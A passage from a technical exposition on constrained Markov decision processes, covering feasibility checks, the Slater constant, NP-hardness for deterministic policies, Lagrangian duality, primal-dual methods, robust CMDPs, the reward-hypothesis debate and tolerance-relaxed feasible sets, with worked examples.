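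The stationary policy is guaranteed to match the original only in expected totals. For example, a robot might always search on a high battery, but search on a low battery only until its first rescue and always recharge on a low battery after that. Starting on a low battery, it has an expected discounted total of 0.53 rescues and never needs more than one. The matching stationary policy searches with probability 0.88 whenever the battery is low. Its expected total is also 0.53, but a single run can include any number of rescues. Memory can therefore matter for the constraints on single episodes described earlier, unless the state includes the relevant history.

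### Checking whether the set is empty

With one constraint, we can check feasibility by solving an ordinary MDP for the policy with the highest V_1, ignoring the main reward. If that policy's V_1 is below θ_1, no policy is feasible.

Even if each constraint can be met on its own, there may be no policy that meets them all. Suppose the staff also require a main total of at least 16 from a low start. The robot can reach 16.22 by searching in both states, and it can avoid rescues by recharging. But every policy that reaches 16 has at least 0.59 expected rescues, so with a limit of 0.5 the feasible set is empty.

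A linear program settles the general case. Its variables are the shares x(s, a) and one more number t:

maximise t subject to the flow equations, x ≥ 0, and Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) r_i(s, a) ≥ (1 − γ)(θ_i + t) for every i.

The number t is the margin by which a policy exceeds all its thresholds at once. If the largest possible t is negative, the feasible set is empty. Otherwise, the solution gives the occupancy measure of a feasible policy, and dividing each state-action pair's occupancy by the total for its state gives the policy's action probabilities.

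The program has one share per state-action pair, one equation per state and one inequality per constraint, so it grows in proportion to the problem. Szepesvári writes that such programs can be solved in polynomial time if they are well-conditioned, meaning that small errors in the numbers do not change the answer much. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, states the polynomial bound for randomised policies without this condition. The condition is unnecessary if the transition probabilities, rewards and thresholds are exact fractions, because the time needed is then polynomial in the number of digits, but it matters a lot when the numbers are estimates.

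### The room inside the set

The Slater constant ζ measures how far the feasible set is from being empty. For one constraint, it is the largest margin by which any policy can exceed the threshold:

ζ = max over π of V_1(π) − θ_1.

For several constraints, ζ is the largest margin that one policy can achieve on all of them at once, which is the optimal t in the linear program above. The name comes from Slater's condition in optimisation theory, which requires a point that satisfies every inequality strictly. In a CMDP, the condition holds when ζ is above 0.

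The robot can avoid rescues, so V_1 can reach 0 and the limit of 0.5 gives ζ = 0.5. If the staff forbid rescues, the threshold and ζ are both 0. Some policies are still feasible, but in occupancy space they form only a flat triangle on one side of the pyramid, with no interior. The same is true whenever a designer forbids an event that some policy can avoid, since the auxiliary reward is never positive and no policy can exceed a threshold of 0. Two opposed constraints that fix a total at an exact value also make ζ at most 0.

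When ζ is small, a modest estimation error can make a set that has members look empty. This happens, for example, if ζ is 0.01 and the estimate of every policy's total is 0.02 too low.

The constant ζ has the same units as the auxiliary total, so multiplying r_1 and θ_1 by ten multiplies ζ by ten without changing which policies are feasible. It also describes only the policy furthest inside the limit, and even when ζ is large, that policy may earn very little main reward.

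### How the set changes with the starting distribution

The starting distribution μ appears in the flow equations, so changing μ moves the polytope. Szepesvári gives an example with two states, left and right. The agent can stay or move right from the left state, but can only stay once it is in the right state. The auxiliary reward is 0 for staying on the left, −1 for moving and +1 for being on the right. The threshold is 0. The discount factor is also 0, so only the first step counts.

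Let β be the probability of starting on the left and p the probability of staying there. The expected total is −β(1 − p) + (1 − β), so a policy is feasible if p ≥ (2β − 1)/β.

- If β is at most 0.5, every policy is feasible.
- If β is 0.75, the agent has to stay with probability at least 2/3.
- If β is 1, only the policy that always stays is feasible.

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 makes the set empty for any β above 0.9, because even a policy that always stays has a total of 1 − β, which is less than 0.1.

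Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the starting distributions with a non-empty feasible set form a convex set. If each of two starting distributions has a feasible policy, so does any mixture of them, because the two policies' occupancy measures can be mixed in the same proportions. In the example with a threshold of 0.1, this set is the interval from β = 0 to β = 0.9.

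The reverse doesn't hold. With β = 0.5, the higher threshold can be met, even though it can't be met from the left state alone, because good starts on the right make up for bad starts on the left. A designer who tests a system on a favourable mix of starting conditions can therefore find many feasible policies for a limit that no policy can meet from the worst of those conditions.

### Deterministic policies make the check hard

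Engineers often want a policy without randomness. Szepesvári gives the example of a website where what each customer sees depends on the roll of a die, which makes the system hard to explain and leaves it unclear who is accountable. He adds that pseudorandom numbers can make it reproducible but do not solve either problem.

If policies must be deterministic, only those at the corners of the original polytope remain. A problem with 50 states and two actions in each has 2^50 deterministic policies, about 10^15. The linear program no longer helps, because its solution may lie between the corners.

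With one constraint, it is still easy to check whether some deterministic policy satisfies it, since an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy with the highest V_1. With two constraints, the check is NP-hard, as McMahan notes. Nobody knows of a fast general method for an NP-hard problem, and such a method would give fast methods for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to verify. Algorithms that accept a small violation of the constraints can avoid this difficulty.

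The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a classic NP-hard problem. Given a set of nodes joined by one-way arcs, it asks whether some route visits every node exactly once and returns to its start. Szepesvári describes how to turn this question into a CMDP, following Eugene Feinberg's *Constrained discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000):

1. Make each of the N nodes a state and each outgoing arc an action that moves the agent along it with certainty.
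2. Choose a starting node, and give a reward of 1 for every departure from it and 0 for everything else.
3. Require the expected discounted total of this reward to equal 1/(1 − γ^N).

A deterministic policy always leaves a node by the same arc. If it first returns to the start after m steps, it returns every m steps from then on, and its total is 1 + γ^m + γ^(2m) + … = 1/(1 − γ^m). If it never returns, its total is 1. The total is therefore 1/(1 − γ^N) only if the policy first returns after exactly N steps. It cannot visit any other node twice on the way, because it would then repeat the same loop forever and never return to the start. So it visits each of the N nodes once, and its route is a Hamiltonian cycle.

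A CMDP can express an equality constraint as a lower and an upper bound with the same value. Let r_1 be the reward above, with θ_1 = 1/(1 − γ^N), and let r_2 = −r_1, with θ_2 = −1/(1 − γ^N). A deterministic policy is then feasible exactly when it follows a Hamiltonian cycle, so any method that can decide whether a feasible deterministic policy exists can also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

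Randomised policies can meet both constraints even when the graph has no Hamiltonian cycle. *Hamiltonian cycles and subsets of discounted occupational measures* (Eshragh, Filar and colleagues, 2018) describes how this happens. Suppose there are five nodes and γ is 1/2, so the required total is 1/(1 − 1/32) = 32/31. From node 1, the agent can either loop through nodes 4 and 5 back to 1, or go to node 2 and then move between 2 and 3 forever, so the graph has no Hamiltonian cycle. The deterministic policy that takes the loop has a total of 8/7, and the one that goes to node 2 has a total of 1, so both fail. But an agent that takes the loop with probability 1/4 at each visit to node 1 has a total of 1/(1 − 1/4 × 1/8), which is exactly 32/31.

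The linear program finds randomised solutions like this one easily, but one cannot tell from them whether a cycle exists. McMahan adds that allowing randomised policies removes the hardness only for limits on expected totals. The check remains hard for the other kinds of constraint in that analysis, including chance constraints and almost-sure limits.

### Several discount factors

The polytope also requires all the rewards to have the same discount factor, which is not always realistic. Feinberg and Shwartz's *Mixed Criteria* gives the example of a business in which manufacturing costs fall as workers gain experience, while the price of computing falls at a different rate. Safety problems can also need different discount factors, since a designer may discount the task reward but want a late accident to count almost as much as an early one.

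A policy has a different occupancy measure for each discount factor. Each measure satisfies its own linear flow equations, but they must all come from the same policy. For a stationary policy, the ratio x(s, a)/x(s) must therefore be the same in every measure, and this condition is not linear.

Feinberg showed that checking feasibility is NP-hard for problems with m states and 2m − 1 constraints, each with a different discount factor, even if stationary policies may randomise. The number of constraints grows with the number of states, so the result doesn't show that two or three discount factors are enough to make the problem hard.

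Stationary policies may also no longer be enough, because a reward with a lower discount factor loses importance sooner and the best trade-off therefore changes over time. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*, a 1995 paper by Feinberg and Shwartz, shows that if any policy is feasible, there is an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the state from some step onward. Before that step, it may randomise and depend on the step number as well as the state.

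### Feasible sets of states

In the branch of safe reinforcement learning that comes from control engineering, "feasible set" usually means a set of states. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) start from a condition that each state either meets or breaks, such as keeping a minimum distance from obstacles. Their largest feasible set contains the states from which at least one policy can keep meeting the condition forever. A fast car close to an obstacle is outside the set if it cannot brake in time, even if it has not hit anything yet.

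*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) defines a similar set for each policy, containing the states from which that policy stays safe with probability 1. Both papers call a policy "feasible" if its set is not empty, so a policy that is safe only when the car starts out parked counts as feasible. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a stricter property for states, "endless feasibility", which requires that the constraints can still be satisfied in all later states, whichever currently feasible policy the agent follows.

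A policy can belong to the feasible policy set of a CMDP and still pass through states outside the largest feasible set. Suppose a car approaches a parked lorry at 20 metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second each second, so it needs 40 metres to stop. The auxiliary reward is −1 for a crash, without discounting, and the threshold is −0.01. At a distance of 45 metres, the policy brakes with probability 0.995 and otherwise drives on for another half a second. If it drives on, the car is then 35 metres from the lorry and can't stop in time, but the expected auxiliary reward is −0.005, so the policy satisfies the constraint.

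In 0.5% of trips, the car is then 35 metres from the lorry at full speed, and no policy can prevent a crash. That state is outside the largest feasible set. But V_1 is −0.005, which is above the threshold, so the policy is feasible in the CMDP.

Yu and colleagues consider this the main weakness of limits on expected cost, which spread the danger of one moment over a whole trajectory. The two approaches agree if the threshold is 0, because a feasible policy then has no chance of a crash and can never enter a state where a crash is inevitable.

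The state-based approach is more demanding, and it suits systems whose behaviour is predictable. Yu and colleagues and Hao and colleagues both assume that the current state and action fully determine the next state. If the environment is random, a guarantee for all time may be impossible. For example, if a pedestrian can step out at any distance in front of a car, however rarely, no moving car is guaranteed to avoid a collision. The largest feasible set would contain only states in which the car is standing still, whereas many policies that drive the car could still satisfy a 1% limit on collisions.

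## The best policy within the constraints

An optimal constrained policy is a feasible policy with the highest expected main reward of any feasible policy. Formally, π* is optimal if it belongs to the feasible set Π_F and V_0(π*) ≥ V_0(π) for every π in Π_F. An optimal policy exists whenever Π_F is non-empty, because the problem amounts to maximising a linear function of the occupancy measure over a polytope, and a linear function always reaches its maximum at one of the polytope's corners.

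A linear program finds that corner. It resembles the one that checks feasibility, but its objective is the main reward:

maximise (1/(1 − γ)) Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) r_0(s, a) subject to the flow equations, x ≥ 0, and Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) r_i(s, a) ≥ (1 − γ)θ_i for every i.

If the can-collecting robot starts with a low battery and is limited to 0.5 expected discounted rescues, its optimal policy always searches when the battery is high. It searches with probability 0.86 when the battery is low, and otherwise recharges. Its main total is 15.89, compared with 16.22 without the limit and 15.25 for the best deterministic policy that respects the limit.

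### Why the best policy may have to randomise

The two-state example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows why randomness is needed, with less arithmetic. Only the first step counts, and p is again the probability of staying on the left. Moving right has a main reward of 1 and an auxiliary reward of −1. Both rewards are 0 for staying on the left and 1 for being on the right.

If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8, the expected totals are

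V_0 = 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2 = 1 − 0.8p,

V_1 = −0.8(1 − p) + 0.2 = 0.8p − 0.6.

The constraint V_1 ≥ 0 requires p to be at least 0.75. Since V_0 falls as p rises, the best choice is p = 0.75, which earns 0.4. Of the two deterministic policies, always moving earns 1 but is infeasible because V_1 = −0.6, while always staying is feasible but earns 0.2, half as much as the optimum.

The best p depends on how often the agent starts on the left.

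| Probability of starting on the left | Best p | Main reward of the best policy | Main reward of the best feasible deterministic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A policy computed for one starting distribution can therefore fail under another. If the agent starts on the left 90% of the time, the policy with p = 0.75 has V_1 = −0.125. If the agent starts on the left 60% of the time, the same policy is feasible but earns 0.55 when 0.8 is possible. Always staying is optimal if the agent is certain to start on the left or certain to start on the right, but not for most mixtures of the two.

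Ruling out randomness can reduce the best achievable main reward to the lowest of any policy in the problem. If the probability of starting on the left is just above 0.5, the best policy earns almost 1. The only feasible deterministic policy is then to always stay, which earns the minimum, just under 0.5.

An optimal policy needs very little randomness. At a corner of the linear program, the number of nonzero shares is at most the number of states plus the number of constraints. Each state that the agent visits needs at least one nonzero share, so with n constraints at most n are left for additional actions. Some optimal policy therefore randomises in at most n states, however many states the problem has, a result that Szepesvári credits to Altman's book.

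### The Lagrangian and strong duality

The linear program needs the transition probabilities and one variable for every state-action pair, so most learning algorithms take a different route. They move the constraints into the objective with one Lagrange multiplier λ_i ≥ 0 per constraint. The resulting function is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = V_0(π) + Σ_i λ_i (V_i(π) − θ_i).

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and chooses the multipliers to make L as small as possible. If the policy is feasible, every bracket is at least 0, so the opponent minimizes L by setting all the multipliers to 0, which leaves L equal to V_0(π). If the policy misses a threshold, the opponent can push L towards minus infinity by raising the corresponding multiplier without limit. Finding the best policy against this opponent is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem.

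Now reverse the order, so that the multipliers come first and the policy responds to them. The best response has the value

D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ).

For fixed multipliers this is an ordinary MDP with the single reward r_0 + Σ_i λ_i r_i, apart from a constant. For any feasible policy, the extra terms in L cannot be negative, so V_0(π) ≤ L(π, λ) ≤ D(λ). Each choice of multipliers thus gives an upper bound on the best feasible reward. Strong duality means that the lowest of these bounds is exact:

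max over feasible π of V_0(π) = min over λ ≥ 0 of D(λ).

The problem is a linear program in the occupancy measures, and every linear program with a finite optimum has this property. The property therefore holds even though V_0 and V_1 are not concave functions of the action probabilities.

The multipliers also have a limited size if some policy exceeds the threshold by a margin. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, assume such a policy, π', with a margin of ξ. With one constraint and the best multiplier λ*, strong duality gives

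V_0(π*) = D(λ*) ≥ L(π', λ*) ≥ V_0(π') + λ*ξ,

so λ* is at most (V_0(π*) − V_0(π'))/ξ. The largest possible ξ is the Slater constant ζ. When it is small, the best multiplier may be very large, and an algorithm may have to search a wide range.

In the two-state example with a left start 80% of the time, the Lagrangian is

L(p, λ) = 1 − 0.8p + λ(0.8p − 0.6) = 1 − 0.6λ + 0.8p(λ − 1).

If λ is below 1, the best response is p = 0 and D is 1 − 0.6λ. If λ is above 1, the best response is p = 1 and D is 0.2 + 0.2λ. D is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 0.4, the reward of the optimal constrained policy. Always staying has a margin of 0.2 and a reward of 0.2, so the bound on the multiplier is (0.4 − 0.2)/0.2 = 1, which happens to be exact.

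The best multiplier also measures how much main reward is gained by loosening the threshold. For the robot it is about 1.27, so a slightly looser limit on rescues would add about 1.27 units of main reward for each additional expected rescue. This equals the penalty weight at which the robot's two best policies tied.

### The right weight does not pick out the right policy

The best multiplier, λ*, turns the constrained problem into an ordinary MDP, but solving that MDP with standard methods can fail to find the best policy within the constraints. In the example, with λ = 1, the combined reward is 0 + 0 = 0 for staying on the left and 1 − 1 = 0 for moving. Being on the right brings 1 + 1 = 2, whatever the policy. The expected total is therefore 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for every p, so maximizing it does not determine which p to choose.

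Every policy is therefore optimal for the combined reward, including the one that always moves and misses the threshold by 0.6. A standard solver would usually return a deterministic policy, and both deterministic policies are wrong in this problem. Szepesvári calls the mistake the scalarization fallacy. It arises whenever the optimal constrained policy has to randomise, because a randomised policy can be optimal in an ordinary MDP only if the actions it mixes are equally good.

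The combined reward leaves out two conditions. The policy must be feasible, and it must exactly meet every constraint that has a positive multiplier. Among the tied policies, only p = 0.75 satisfies both.

Szepesvári compares this with rock-paper-scissors. If one player plays the three moves with equal probability, the other player's expected winnings are the same under every strategy. But a player who responds by always playing rock will lose once the opponent switches to paper. Only the evenly random strategy leaves the opponent nothing to gain, just as only p = 0.75 leaves nothing to gain from changing λ.

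### The primal-dual method

Primal-dual methods adjust the policy and the multipliers in turn. A typical version has these steps:

1. Choose a starting policy and starting multipliers.
2. Combine the rewards into r_0 + Σ_i λ_i r_i, and improve the policy for this single reward.
3. Estimate the auxiliary totals V_i of the new policy.
4. Replace each λ_i with λ_i − η(V_i − θ_i), or with 0 if that is negative. Here η is a small positive step size.
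5. Go back to step 2.

A multiplier increases while the policy falls short of the corresponding threshold and decreases while the policy exceeds it. Step 2 can use almost any existing algorithm for ordinary MDPs, which explains much of the method's popularity.

The table shows the method applied to the two-state example, with η = 0.1 and a starting multiplier of 0.99. In step 2, the agent uses the best policy for the current combined reward.

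| Round | λ | Best p | V_0 | V_1 | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 1 | −0.6 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.99 |

Round 5 is the same as round 1, so the cycle repeats forever. The multiplier stays close to its best value of 1, but the policy jumps between the two extremes and never comes near 0.75.

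However, the averages over the four rounds are exactly right. The main reward averages (1 + 3 × 0.2)/4 = 0.4, and the auxiliary total averages (−0.6 + 3 × 0.2)/4 = 0.

### Mixture policies and the last policy

Proofs about primal-dual methods commonly use this averaging through a mixture policy, which picks one round's policy at random at the start and follows it throughout. The mixture's expected totals are the averages of the expected totals from each round's policy. After enough rounds, the mixture comes within ε of the best feasible reward and violates each constraint by at most ε.

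Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that such a mixture is impractical because the user has to store every policy from training and the guarantee covers only the average over the random draw. In the example, one draw in four produces an agent that always moves and misses the threshold by 0.6. The mixture is a valid solution of the CMDP, which restricts only expected totals, but a company that draws one policy and installs it in a single machine may reasonably care whether that policy meets the threshold.

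In a small problem, averaging the policies' occupancy measures gives a single policy, here p = 0.75, with the same expected totals. But this requires every policy's occupancy measure, which is rarely available when learning with a large state space. People often use the last policy from training instead, although the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

Updating the multiplier faster than the policy can help the policy settle. Szepesvári simulated a problem with one state and two actions, in which the probability of the costly action had to be at least 0.5. The probability settled at 0.5 after some oscillation when the multiplier changed faster, but kept swinging between its extreme values when the policy changed faster. He noted that nearly all the learning papers with two speeds updated the policy faster, although he had not seen a complete proof that updating the multiplier faster works in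 general.

Another approach is to remove the ties. Entropy is a measure of how random a choice is. Adding a small multiple τ of the policy's entropy to the objective makes the best response to each multiplier unique. In the two-state example, that response becomes

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(λ − 1)/τ)),

which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as λ increases. With τ = 0.1, a multiplier of about 1.11 gives p = 0.75. The update with η = 0.1 that cycled before now settles at this point, and the last policy is the optimal one. In larger problems the entropy term usually shifts the solution a little, so τ has to be small if ε is small.

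Ding and colleagues added an entropy term for the policy and a squared term for the multiplier, and updated the policy and multiplier together with the same step size. They proved a convergence rate for the last policy, which they believe was the first such result for methods that update both at the same speed. Their second algorithm uses optimistic gradients instead of the extra terms and converges much faster in theory. However, its rate depends on properties of the problem, and Lu and colleagues point out that the constants involved may be unbounded.

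Later methods have mostly improved speed and weakened the assumptions. According to Lu and colleagues, the number of policy updates the 2023 entropy-based method needs grows like 1/ε^6, ignoring logarithmic factors. The method also requires every state to have a positive probability of being the starting state, which is false for a robot that always starts with a low battery. Their primal-dual method drops this requirement and needs about 1/ε^3.5 updates, provided that the initial policy is good enough. Halving ε multiplies this bound by about 11, compared with 64 for the older one.

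If the algorithm solves the entropy-regularised problem almost completely before each change in the multipliers, the number of policy updates falls to about 1/ε², but the program becomes more cumbersome because it needs one loop inside another. With K policy updates per change in the multipliers, the exponent on 1/ε is 2 + 3/2^K, so most of the benefit arrives by K = 3 or 4. These are counts of policy updates, not of samples from the environment. The guarantee still allows the last policy to miss each threshold by up to ε.

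### Duality can fail when the transition model is uncertain

Everything so far assumes one fixed set of transition probabilities, even if the learner does not know them. Engineers sometimes want a policy that works for a range of models, because a machine wears out or a simulator is inaccurate. A robust CMDP defines each V_i as the lowest expected total under any model in the range. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that strong duality can fail for robust CMDPs.

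Their counterexample has a home state and an away state. At home, the agent can stay or try to leave. From the away state, it always returns home at the next step. The main reward is 1 per step at home, and the auxiliary reward is 1 per step away. An attempt to leave succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. A probability of 0.75 is the worst case for the main reward, because the agent is then away more often, and 0.25 is the worst case for the auxiliary reward.

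For a discount factor of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.1, I calculated the best policy that depends only on the current state from their formulas. It tries to leave with probability 0.42 and has a worst-case main total of 1.727. The lowest value of D is 1.755, so no multiplier closes the gap of about 0.03. At the multiplier that minimises D, about 2.45, always staying and always trying to leave are tied, and the best policy scores lower than both. In the ordinary CMDP, the best policy was one of the tied policies.

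An agent that draws "always stay" with probability 0.55 and "always try to leave" with probability 0.45 reaches 1.755 and meets the threshold. With a single known model, some stationary policy would match this mixture. Here, matching it requires one policy when attempts succeed 75% of the time and a different one when they succeed 25% of the time. The gap arises because no single stationary policy matches the mixture in both cases.

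Ma and colleagues note that a gap does not prove that primal-dual methods must fail. Their alternative uses no multipliers. In each round, it evaluates the worst-case totals and raises either an auxiliary total that is below its threshold or a main total that is below the best found so far. Part of the result's error shrinks with more rounds, and the rest is fixed and proportional to how much the models differ. On a small grid where the floor was slippery only during testing, the method learned a longer but safer route, while a version that ignored the uncertainty took the shortest one.

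### Can a single reward express a constrained goal?

The two-state example is relevant to the dispute over Sutton's reward hypothesis, the conjecture that one expected sum of rewards can express any goal. A constrained goal looks like a counterexample, since no weighting of the two rewards makes p = 0.75 the only optimum. Defenders and critics often disagree because they make different assumptions about what a goal is and what it means for a reward to express one.

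Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories. They prove that a single reward can represent these preferences exactly when five axioms hold:

- Completeness: for any two distributions, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
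- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third distribution, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* concludes that anyone who writes a reward function has accepted all five, whether or not they suit the task.

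A constrained goal violates independence and continuity, and the two-state example shows both. When the agent starts on the left 80% of the time, always staying is better than always moving, because always moving is infeasible. Mixing each option equally with a certain start on the right lowers the chance of a left start to 40%. Always moving then becomes feasible and earns 1, while always staying earns 0.6. The preference reverses because it depends on the starting distribution, and this violates independence.

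The policy p = 0.75 earns 0.4, always staying earns 0.2, and always moving is infeasible. This ranking violates continuity, which requires some mixture of p = 0.75 and always moving to be exactly as good as always staying. No such mixture exists, because p = 0.75 alone ranks above always staying, while adding even the smallest chance of always moving makes the mixture infeasible and puts it below.

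*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. It proves that some tasks of each kind have no suitable reward function. For example, suppose an agent visits two states with the same two actions, and the task is to choose a different action in each state. Two policies do this. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so the two policies that repeat the same action are also optimal, even though they fail the task.

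In small environments, they also tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also found efficient algorithms that construct a reward whenever one exists. Their assumptions include deterministic policies, a finite environment, and a reward that depends only on the current step. The negative results therefore do not apply directly to a constrained problem whose solution is randomised, although the argument about tied actions is the same.

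Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examine whether a single reward can express a constrained goal. The single reward must rank all policies in the same order as the original goal, with the same states, actions, transitions and discount factor. They prove that a goal with several rewards has such an equivalent only if it amounts to a fixed linear weighting of those rewards. Their constrained goal ranks feasible policies by main reward and places infeasible policies below them, ordered by total auxiliary reward. No single reward reproduces this ranking except in trivial cases, such as when every policy is feasible or the two rewards rank policies identically.

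In the two-state example, the infeasible policies get closer to the threshold as p rises from 0 to 0.75, so their rank improves. As p rises from 0.75 to 1, the feasible policies earn less, so their rank falls. No single reward can produce this ranking, because the expected total under any single reward is a linear function of p, which cannot rise and then fall.

The reward hypothesis is easier to defend if only the best policy matters, since Skalse and Abate concede that every deterministic stationary policy is optimal under some reward. They consider this standard too weak, because in a complex environment the learner almost never finds the best policy, and the reward then has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. This seems right for safety, where a slightly infeasible policy can be very different from a badly infeasible one. Even under the weaker standard, a policy that has to randomise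 can never be the only optimum.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) wrote *Scalar reward is not enough* in response to an essay in which David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton argue that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. Silver and his co-authors hold that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk, and that a general solution will cover special cases, including problems with several objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry. They add that an agent that tracks its objectives separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, and that relying on one number makes unsafe behaviour more likely.

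Their main technical point is that some good trade-offs lie in concave parts of the frontier of possible outcomes, where no linear weighting makes them optimal. This applies to CMDPs only if policies must be deterministic. With randomised policies, the possible combinations of V_0 to V_n form a convex set, so every optimal constrained policy is at least tied for best under some weighting. The remaining difficulty is that other policies may tie with it, which is a smaller problem than having no suitable weighting.

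Szepesvári takes a position between the two camps. He concludes that a CMDP cannot in general be rewritten as an MDP with the same states and actions, so the reward hypothesis is limiting when read literally. But he also reads it as advice to study single-objective problems first, and he finds some support for that advice because most of the work in a primal-dual method is improving a policy for one combined reward.

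### Putting safety strictly first

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops only one of the two axioms, continuity, and keeps independence. It builds on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner that such preferences correspond to a list of numbers compared lexicographically, so each number matters only if all the earlier ones are tied.

Shakerinava and colleagues assume, as their safety axiom, that any chance of an unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every safe alternative. Together with their other axioms, this leads to a reward with exactly two components, one tracking the probability of staying safe and the other tracking ordinary reward. They then prove that in lexicographic problems, as in ordinary MDPs, some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. They attribute the loss of this property in CMDPs to the violation of independence.

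The theorem assumes that both components are discounted. The safety component counts an unsafe event in full whenever it happens, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly. Discounting the safety component would satisfy the assumption but make later accidents count less.

Shakerinava and colleagues compare the approaches on a task where the shortest path to a target crosses an unsafe region. The lexicographic solution goes around the region, and a constraint that allows no time inside gives the same path. A penalty, or a constraint that allows some time inside, can lead to the shorter path through the region.

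Putting the auxiliary reward first differs most from using a CMDP when some risk is acceptable. In the two-state example, an agent that puts the auxiliary reward first always stays on the left and earns 0.2, because policies with a higher V_1 always rank higher. In the CMDP, V_1 only has to reach the threshold, so the agent can earn 0.4. A can-collecting robot that puts avoiding rescues first also gives up reward. It never searches on a low battery, and its total from a low start is 15.25 instead of 15.89.

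Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is appropriate only when objectives cannot be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice. A delivery drone, for example, has some chance of crashing on every flight, so if avoiding a crash strictly came first, the best policy would be never to fly.

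## Feasible sets relaxed by a tolerance

Putting safety strictly first leaves no room for small shortfalls. Most of the theory of learning in CMDPs goes the other way and accepts a policy that misses a threshold by a little. The relaxed feasible set contains every policy that comes within a tolerance ε_i ≥ 0 of each threshold:

Π_ε = {π : V_i(π) ≥ θ_i − ε_i for every i}.

When all tolerances are 0, the relaxed feasible set is the ordinary feasible set Π_F. In the cost form, which *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) uses, the tolerance ε_i relaxes the condition J_i(π) ≤ d_i to J_i(π) ≤ d_i + ε_i.

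### How the set grows

Any policy that meets a threshold also meets a lower one, so Π_ε contains Π_F, and raising a tolerance can only add policies. Each constraint bounds the polytope of occupancy measures with a hyperplane, and a tolerance shifts that hyperplane outwards, parallel to itself. The relaxed set is still a polytope, so a linear program can still find its best policy. Once the hyperplane has moved past the last vertex, the constraint has no effect.

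The relaxed set can have members when the original has none. If the linear program that checks feasibility gives a largest margin t of −0.1, a tolerance of 0.1 on every constraint is just enough to make the set non-empty. More generally, a tolerance of ε on every constraint raises the Slater constant from ζ to ζ + ε.

The two-state example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows both effects. When the agent starts on the left 80% of the time and stays there with probability p, the totals are V_0 = 1 − 0.8p and V_1 = 0.8p − 0.6. Raising p makes the policy safer but lowers its reward, so the best policy has the lowest p that the constraint allows.

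| Tolerance | Lowest p, threshold 0 | Best main reward | Lowest p, threshold 0.3 | Best main reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.4 | none | none |
| 0.05 | 0.6875 | 0.45 | none | none |
| 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0, a tolerance of 0.1 lowers the optimal p from 0.75 to 0.625 and raises the reward from 0.4 to 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, no policy is feasible, because even an agent that always stays reaches only 0.2. A tolerance of 0.1 makes only that policy feasible, and larger tolerances make more policies feasible.

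In the second case, the software finds a solution with a tolerance of 0.1, although no policy can meet the requirement as written. A designer who checks only whether the software found a solution could miss this problem, but computing t first would reveal it.

### How much reward a tolerance can buy

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) study the perturbation function, which gives the best main reward for a given shift in the thresholds and equals −∞ wherever no policy is feasible. They prove that this function is concave, so each further unit of tolerance adds at most as much reward as the one before.

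The proof averages the occupancy measures of the best policy for a tolerance of 0.1 and the best policy for a tolerance of 0.3. The resulting policy's totals are the average of theirs, so it satisfies a tolerance of 0.2. Its reward is also the average of theirs, and the best policy for 0.2 must earn at least that much.

The Lagrange multiplier limits the whole gain. For any policy π in the relaxed set of a problem with one constraint, strong duality gives

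V_0(π*) = D(λ*) ≥ V_0(π) + λ*(V_1(π) − θ_1) ≥ V_0(π) − λ*ε,

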